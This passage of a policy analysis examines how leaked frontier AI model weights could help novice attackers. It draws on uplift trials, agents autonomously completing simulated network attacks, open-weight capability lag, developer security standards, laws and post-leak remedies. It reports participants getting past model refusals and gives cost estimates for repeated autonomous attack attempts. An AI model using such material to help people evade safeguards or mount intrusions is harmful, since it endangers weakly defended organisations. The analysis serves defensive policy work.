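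Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices must sometimes have rejected good answers or asked poor questions. The gain was in the novices' answers rather than in anything they made, and laboratory work requires more than correct answers. The two studies used several of the same models, so the models' age can't explain why one found a large effect and the other did not.

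Nearly 90 percent of the participants told Zhang and colleagues that they had little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. For questions like these, stolen weights would have added little to what an ordinary account offered, at least in 2025. Developers have since had reason to tighten their filters, and stolen weights would become more attractive if those filters worked.

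Earlier trials were small and mostly found no effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, lists one clear exception, in which Anthropic measured an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's results on acquiring biological weapons contributed to its decision to put Opus 4 under stricter protection.

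| Trial | Participants | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-planning exercise, 2024 | 15 teams | Models and the web against the web alone | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Claude 3, including a helpful-only version | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Questions and design problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
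| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | No significant uplift in the main measure |

### Novices and simulated cyberattacks

Hacking happens entirely on computers, so a model can do much more of the work itself. UK AISI commissioned RAND to test whether models help people with limited hacking skills. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of challenges that make up a complete attack.

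Most of the overall gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without a model. On the easiest, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning the model gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. If that happens outside a trial, models may increase the number of people who attempt attacks as well as the share who succeed.

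Half of the people with models met refusals, and 40 percent of that half had to follow up at least three times. A leaked copy without refusals would have saved them this trouble. The trial doesn't show how many more would then have finished, but refusals can't be the only reason almost everyone failed the harder chains, since half of the people with models met none.

Months later, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND researchers gave the same challenges to the programming agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, whereas the human participants had had eight hours. Solving all of them cost less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the main human contribution was to intervene when a process got stuck.

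No novices took part in the retest. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could have done the same, a reasonable inference given how simple the instructions were. But the researchers knew that each challenge had a solution, while someone attacking a real company wouldn't know whether to keep paying for further attempts. The challenges also had no defenders trying to stop the agent.

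The 2026 case study *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* followed one novice with a hacking agent through almost a year of practice. One person's experience can show what a beginner finds confusing, but not how often beginners succeed.

### Whether a novice could direct a whole attack

UK AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

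AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. The two versions of Mythos Preview had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, and if they were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18 percent of the time. However, the newer version also finished a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

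A model that fails most of the time can still be useful to a patient attacker. If each attempt has an independent 30 percent chance, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

Each attempt on the range could use up to 100 million tokens. A rented server producing 1,000 tokens a second would take about 28 hours to generate them, which would cost $667 at $24 an hour. This is within RAND's $1,000 budget for amateurs, although a model like Mythos may need more expensive hardware.

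Directing such an attack would take much less skill than carrying it out, since the model chooses the steps. But the tests began with the model already inside the network. A novice would have to get in first, perhaps with a stolen password or with the model's help. The ranges also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. A company that watches its network could notice a failed first attempt and block the next four.

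AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but AISI cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones. A novice using the model could still have many possible victims, because small organisations with outdated software and nobody watching the network are closer to the test conditions than a large bank is.

### What cases of misuse can add

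Real cases could show whether amateurs succeed outside a test. Anthropic's study of banned accounts suggests that low-skilled attackers already seek many kinds of help from AI, but it doesn't show whether their attacks worked or whether they could have done the same with only a search engine.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and security companies build a shared database linking misuse of models to malicious activity elsewhere. This would help show what low-skilled users gain from models, because the developer usually sees the conversation while the victim sees the attack. After a leak, the developer would no longer see the conversation, so threat reports from AI companies could become less informative just when amateurs gained a model they could use privately.

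Evidence about skilled attackers doesn't fill this gap, because the same model could be very useful to a trained team and of little use to a beginner. In June 2026, Anthropic stated in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, though the company judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A well-resourced group can employ specialists to catch the model's mistakes and buy the equipment needed to act on its correct answers. Hong and colleagues' novices lacked that expertise and worked in a laboratory that someone else had equipped.

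Skilled people do not always gain more. In the RAND trial, the observed gains were larger for novices, perhaps because technical participants already knew what the model could teach them. Skill matters most when the user has to check the model's work or do part of the task by hand, and less when an agent can detect its own failures and try again.

### How long a leaked model would stay ahead

A leak adds less risk as open-weight models improve. Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by the age of the closed models that the best open ones now match.

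| Measurement | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attacks | July 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The two UK AISI figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the October 2026 figure for GLM-5.3, by then the best open model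 on Epoch's index of hacking ability.

A difference in ability is not easy to convert into months. Epoch AI estimates that open models trailed by an average of 8 points on its index of general ability, which it equates with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released the two more than eight months apart, twice the estimated average lag.

A lag also measures only how long open models took to match a closed model they have already caught up with, so it doesn't show how long they will take to match the newest one. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, probably the best open model when it came out, was significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

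The Decoder reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in the two institutes' joint tests but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. One test measured how far each model got towards exploiting 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 could not reach the hardest levels.

The head start that a leak gives also depends on when the leak happens:

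head start = lag − age of the model when it leaks − time needed to get the copy running

If a model leaked three months after its release and an engineer took one month to get it running, it would have a head start of three months with a seven-month lag and none with a four-month lag. If the weights leaked two months before release, the model's age would be minus two months, and the head start would be eight months with the longer lag or five with the shorter one. Leaks of unreleased models are therefore much more serious than leaks of old ones.

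### Whether a few months matter

If open models will soon match whatever leaks, protecting the weights may do little more than delay attackers briefly. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, makes a related argument about restricting access to the Mythos models. He agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that powerful hacking abilities can no longer be kept from malicious people. On this view, organisations should prepare for attackers who have models with these abilities, however they get them.

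Experiments with open models lend this some support. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates, for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so a leaked model that could do only this would give attackers little new. Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that an attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

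A similar argument applies to closed models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics have pointed out that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sells access to, equals Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. A leak of Mythos Preview would therefore have added little raw ability to what was already on sale. But it would have let people avoid the kind of filters and monitoring that GPT-5.5's customers have to get past, which matters more for an attacker than for a security team with permission to use the model.

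AISI points out that defenders can use those months to prepare. If they find and fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, 66 percent of the flaws remain after four months and 48 percent after seven. If the model leaks at the beginning of that period, attackers can search for all of them.

Fixing a flaw also takes longer than finding it, because somebody has to write an update and everyone has to install it. Many people had not installed the update when WannaCry spread. The model in the Firefox experiment exploited this delay, which also supports this side of the argument. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos argues that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, can't change tactics in a week.

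Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, makes the best case for openness in the same article. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July, and he argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. His argument applies to published weights, which hospitals and security companies can use as freely as criminals can. Most legitimate organisations would not run stolen weights, so a leak would help attackers more than defenders unless the developer gave defenders access to the same model through its own service.

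The case for indifference is therefore strong for an old model, or one only slightly better at answering questions. It is weakest for a new agent that can carry out attacks no open model can, because such an agent supplies much of the skill a novice lacks. Open models' lag in hacking ability doesn't establish how far they lag in biology. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests, and developers could lengthen the lag in biology by removing dangerous material from an open model's training data.

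## What company policies and laws require, and what can be done after a leak

Nobody can take back leaked weights, so company policies and laws deal mainly with preventing a leak. Anthropic and Google plan to stop criminals and most other attackers who lack a state's resources, while OpenAI is less specific about which attackers it plans to stop. The laws mostly let developers decide how strong their protection should be. After a leak, a developer can get public links removed and take legal action against people who sell access, but it can do little about an amateur who runs the model at home.

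### Which attackers the companies plan for

METR is a research organisation that tests AI models. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that have published policies on severe risks.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving the protections it calls ASL-3, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had defined the security part of ASL-3 as strong protection against most people who might try to steal weights, including activists, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and state hackers who use broad methods not aimed specifically at Anthropic. The standard doesn't cover states that specifically target the company, or roughly ten other groups with similar resources. Less-skilled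 outsiders are well within the range of attackers Anthropic plans to stop.

Until May 2025, Anthropic excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It then extended the exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general and to any insider working for a state. Anthropic explained that the biological and chemical dangers it had in mind involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any request) was more likely to lead to this than theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing a model.

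This reasoning works only if the thief keeps the weights. An employee who published them would also give many people a model without safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't fix that the way it can fix a jailbreak. Few employees are capable of doing this, which lowers the risk, but one could still cause the harm. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks both apparently came from people with legitimate access.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends Security Level 2+ for models that could greatly assist with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Level 2+ adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government to RAND's SL2. These include background checks for staff with sensitive access, a team that deals with insider risk, and testers who imitate advanced hacking groups.

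Google acknowledges that a leak of weights with dangerous biological abilities could be highly damaging, but still settles for security level 2+. Its reason is that the people who would gain most from such a model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it, whereas an OC3 group might. The weakness in this reasoning, as in Anthropic's argument about insiders, is that these people don't have to steal the model if a more capable thief publishes it.

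For hacking, Google gives a different reason. It thinks well-resourced states might want a model that can help with hacking, but that automated defences and other adaptation after a theft could limit the damage enough that stronger security would not be worth slowing innovation for. That depends on how quickly hospitals, small companies and other likely victims can adapt.

OpenAI describes its protective measures in more detail than the attackers they are meant to stop. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption of unreleased weights, continuous monitoring, detailed logs, approval by more than one person, and layers of security for network, device and personnel risks. OpenAI last revised an older policy, its *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, lists elements the policy lacks, including a discussion of which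 attackers OpenAI planned to withstand.

That may change, as OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had already tightened security around Astra, a model in development that it suspected of having critical hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restrictions on network access, and stronger protection and encryption of weights.

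| Company | Attackers it plans to stop | Attackers it excludes or doesn't specify | Closest RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (ASL-3) | Non-state attackers, ordinary employees, untargeted state campaigns | States that target the company, a few groups with similar resources, sophisticated insiders | Between SL2 and SL3 |
| Google (Security Level 2+) | Opportunistic professionals, with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | Well-resourced states | Between SL2 and SL3 |
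| OpenAI | Unauthorised access in general | Not set out by class of attacker | No clear match |

Even Anthropic's and Google's standards match RAND's levels only loosely. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so a standard that doesn't cover sophisticated insiders falls short of it, even if it stops every criminal gang. Google adopts the aims of RAND's levels but not the specific measures, and it may accept weaker security if other public models with similar abilities have less protection. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the 2+ standard but points out that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

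Both companies recommend stronger security for more capable models. Google recommends SL3 for models that have substantially sped up AI development and SL4 for models that could replace its AI research teams. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone.

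If a model could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, Anthropic recommends that its developer show that theft of the weights won't make individuals and small teams much more dangerous. It is unclear whether this includes weights that someone else stole. Anthropic's only examples of security measures are precautions against opportunistic theft, which would do little to stop the professional groups most able to supply those individuals with a copy.

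### Measures that keep amateurs out

In its May 2024 study of weight security, RAND named several measures that developers should take first. It said that none was in wide use but all were feasible within a year. The table combines the measures that matter most against amateurs with some ordinary precautions.

| Measure | What it prevents | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies of the weights | Theft of a forgotten copy from a poorly protected server | An attack on the main servers |
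| Fewer people with access | Access through one of many employees' accounts | A mistake or betrayal by one of the remaining people |
| Logins that require a physical device | Use of a stolen or guessed password | Malware on a computer where the employee has already logged in |
| Interfaces that run the model without exposing the weights | Copying by someone who takes over a researcher's account | A flaw in the interface |
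| Limits on outgoing data | Quick copying of a large file | Slow copying, or a drive that somebody carries out of the building |
| Prompt updates and a list of permitted programs | Attacks on known flaws, and malware on staff computers | A flaw that nobody has reported |
| Vetting of vendors and their software | Entry through a supplier's weak login or infected program | A break-in at a supplier that passed the checks |

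Developers can also require two people to approve access to the weights. Anthropic lists this among the more than 100 security controls it had in place when it introduced ASL-3. The effect can be large. In Nevo's example, each of 50 employees had a 2 percent chance of leaking the weights, which made the chance of at least one leak nearly two thirds. If any access needed two people, a leak would need at least two willing employees, and the chance of that is

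1 − 0.98^50 − 50 × 0.02 × 0.98^49 ≈ 0.26

or about 26 percent. With only ten employees, it falls from 18 percent to 1.6 percent, so the two measures work much better together than separately.

The same calculation applies to stolen accounts, but its assumption of independence is less reliable there, because one convincing fake email could fool several employees. For disloyal employees, the calculation probably overstates the risk, because two people willing to leak the weights would still have to find each other, and asking the wrong colleague could expose them.

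Anthropic considers limits on outgoing data the security control most specific to model weights. Its systems can block a transfer that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. In May 2025, it called these limits preliminary and hoped to make them strict enough that even an intruder who had taken over much of its network would struggle to copy a model unnoticed. The work also helped Anthropic learn what data normally leaves its systems, which makes it easier to tell a theft from a routine backup.

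Decoys might be particularly useful against amateurs. Anthropic planned in 2024 to place fake model weights on its systems and watch for anyone who touched them. Legitimate staff have no reason to open a decoy, so an alert is unlikely to be a false alarm. An experienced intruder might suspect a trap, but an amateur who finds a folder of apparently unprotected weights is more likely to try to download it.

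Few of these measures would have helped in the Claude Mythos Preview case, in which outsiders reportedly used a vendor's access to run the model through its interface, without obtaining the weights. Developers can reduce this risk by vetting vendors and giving each one only the access it needs. But they have less control over a vendor's staff than over their own, and may not know when someone new is using an account.

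### What the reported security standing would mean

According to Daily Sabah, the Financial Times cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter when it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to it. Nothing public shows who carried out the assessments or how they tested the companies' defences.

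A former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security told the Financial Times that they did not fully meet even SL3, according to *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高* in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. He thought they were far below the level needed to keep out a state as capable as China. He now directs research at a think tank that works on AI policy, so he has relevant knowledge but is not a neutral auditor.

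If the account is right, an ordinary amateur would have little chance of stealing either company's best weights, since SL2 is already meant to stop more capable attackers, but a determined state might well succeed. Being just below SL3 would matter most with criminal gangs and insiders, whom SL3 is meant to stop and who might supply amateurs with a copy. The small shortfall from SL3 could therefore matter more for amateurs' access to the weights than the much larger shortfall from SL5.

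Closing that smaller gap looks achievable. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks the level down into 262 controls, adapted from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They cover 31 kinds of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND expects that a company could introduce the controls in stages over six to 12 months. Anthropic's figure of more than 100 controls isn't directly comparable, because a company may count as one control what RAND splits into several.

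Going beyond SL3 would be much more disruptive. UDN reports that it would involve disconnecting systems from outside networks, tightly controlling the supply chain and restricting employees' access, all of which would slow development. Security experts attributed the present weaknesses to cost, competition and too little government involvement. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival with weaker security, which is one reason Anthropic and Google want the whole industry to adopt the higher levels.

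### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article that imposes this duty does not specify any class of attacker, but the act's introductory text mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft of models.

Developers can show that they comply with the law by following a voluntary code of practice, which is more specific than the law. A company that signs the code's chapter on safety and security must define which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code doesn't require a particular RAND security level. It also exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief could download the better model.

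METR has drafted an example policy for developers to adapt, which gives an idea of what signing might involve. One version (METR, 2025) includes encryption of unreleased weights among the necessary measures. A later version, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (METR, 2025), draws mainly on the EU code, and METR says it does not consider the example state of the art.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". That wording covers everyone from a disloyal employee to a foreign intelligence service, but it sets no minimum level of protection against any of them. A company can face a civil penalty for breaking its own framework, so vague commitments are safer for it.

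The companies keep their legal frameworks separate from their voluntary policies. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 that covers weight protection and incident response. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* both for SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU code. The full version may list attackers that the summary does not.

The duties to report a theft vary more than the duties to prevent one. Signatories to the EU code must report a serious security breach involving their model, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning of it. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that discovers a theft has no duty under that part of the law to report it before such harm occurs. New York's RAISE Act,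 which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law but shortens the deadline to 72 hours.

Reporting a theft early matters a great deal for preventing second-hand use, because the authorities might still arrest the thief or interrupt a sale in the weeks before a public copy appears. Once thousands of people have the files, a report can help defenders prepare but can no longer contain the leak.

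### Takedown requests and the legal status of weights

The quickest legal tool after a public leak is a takedown request. Under American copyright law, a website that hosts its users' files can avoid liability for them by promptly removing material when the copyright owner sends a valid notice. The uploader can object, and the site must then restore the file in 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

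Whether model weights qualify for copyright is uncertain. People write the training program and choose the data, but an automatic procedure sets the weights. In 2025, an American appeals court confirmed that copyright requires a human author. That case concerned a picture made by an AI system, so it did not settle the question for weights. A developer could argue that its staff's choices shaped them. The computer code and documents that come with a leaked model are easier to protect, because people wrote them. Anlatan's notice to GitHub concerned its server software as well as the NovelAI model.

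A copyright takedown notice may get leaked weights removed even if it is unclear whether copyright protects them. To contest the notice, the uploader has to give their name and address and accept that the developer may sue, which an anonymous leaker is unlikely to do. The hosting site also has little reason to defend a stranger's upload of a stolen model, and it can delete the file under its own rules even if copyright doesn't apply. Notices don't work when no company hosts the file, as with BitTorrent, where a developer can get web pages that list the download removed but not the download itself.

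Trade secret law fits stolen weights better than copyright law does. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, as with a closed model behind strong security. But the copyright procedure doesn't cover trade secrets, so a developer that relied only on secrecy would generally have to persuade a court to order a removal, or hope that the site cooperated.

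Publication weakens a developer's trade secret claim. In 2004, a California appeals court overturned an order that barred a man from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. He had copied the program from elsewhere on the internet, and it had spread so widely that its information was probably no longer secret. A court could treat weights differently, but the case suggests that a developer has to act within days, while relatively few people have a copy.

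### Whether any law reaches the second-hand user

Some laws can apply to people who use weights that someone else stole. American federal law makes it a crime to receive or possess a trade secret knowing that it was stolen. Prosecutors must also show that the person intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner. Someone selling access to a stolen model could easily meet these conditions, but a hobbyist who downloads the model out of curiosity probably wouldn't.

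In both the United States and the European Union, developers can also sue people who use a trade secret despite knowing, or having good reason to know, that it was stolen. Finding them is difficult, and a lawsuit for damages is little threat to someone with only a few thousand dollars. Lawsuits work better against a company that builds a stolen model into a product.

EU and American AI laws impose security duties on developers, not on people who download leaked weights. Someone who uses a leaked model to write ransomware or make a weapon commits the same crime as someone who does it with a textbook. Criminal laws against these acts are probably a stronger deterrent than any rule about the weights, but they usually apply only after the person has started planning or carrying out the crime.

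If a suspect ran a leaked model on their own computer, investigators would have no developer records of the suspect's requests and would have to look for evidence on that computer. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that the UK should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to criminals' use of open-weight models before such use becomes routine. Most recorded criminal use so far has involved closed models. A leaked model would raise the same legal questions, and investigators would have less time to settle them because the model could be more capable than any openly available one.

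### What a watermark can do

A watermark helps a developer prove where a copy came from. One way to make one is to train the model to give unusual answers to a few secret questions. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unrelated model would give each of those answers by chance one time in 100. If a suspicious chatbot gave all five expected answers, the chance of a coincidence would be

0.01^5 = 10^−10

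or one in ten billion. The developer could use this result to ask a hosting company to shut the chatbot down, or as evidence in court.

A developer that gives weights to several partners can also mark each copy differently. Six marks, each either present or absent, can distinguish 64 copies, so the developer could tell which partner's copy had leaked. This might have deterred the customer's employee who leaked Mistral's model, if he had known that the file could be traced to his employer. It would deter an outside hacker much less, because the marks would identify the hacked partner rather than the thief.

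A watermark doesn't help against someone who runs the model privately, because the developer can't query the model to check for it. An engineer may also weaken the watermark by fine-tuning the model or merging it with another. Watermarks are therefore most useful against people who distribute or sell a leaked model, and only if the developer finds the service and can get someone to act.

### Whether developers have a plan for a leak

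No developer is known to have published a detailed plan for what it would do if its weights became public. Anthropic's July 2026 policy includes theft among the risks to prevent but contains no such plan.

OpenAI comes closer, with a general response plan for AI safety incidents and a separate one for cybersecurity incidents. Its public summary describes how staff would assess an incident's severity, contain it, find the cause and report it to the authorities where necessary. According to the summary, the first warning could come from a journalist, a regulator or activity outside OpenAI's own services, any of which would be plausible after a leak. But OpenAI could do little to contain a leak once the files are on strangers' computers, and the summary doesn't explain what the company would do then.

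Google aims to share information with governments if a model reaches one of the company's critical levels of ability and poses a material risk to public safety that Google has not reduced. A leaked model with dangerous abilities could meet both conditions. But Google would share only what it thought relevant, and could take confidentiality into account.

A company may have a private plan, and it has good reason not to publish every detail, because a thief who knew how it looked for stolen copies could avoid the places it watched. It could safely publish other parts, such as how soon it would tell the public, which government agencies it would call, and whether hospitals and software makers would get early access to its best model so that they could find their own weaknesses before attackers do. Defenders would need to know these things before a leak so that they don't spend the hours afterwards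 working out whom to contact.
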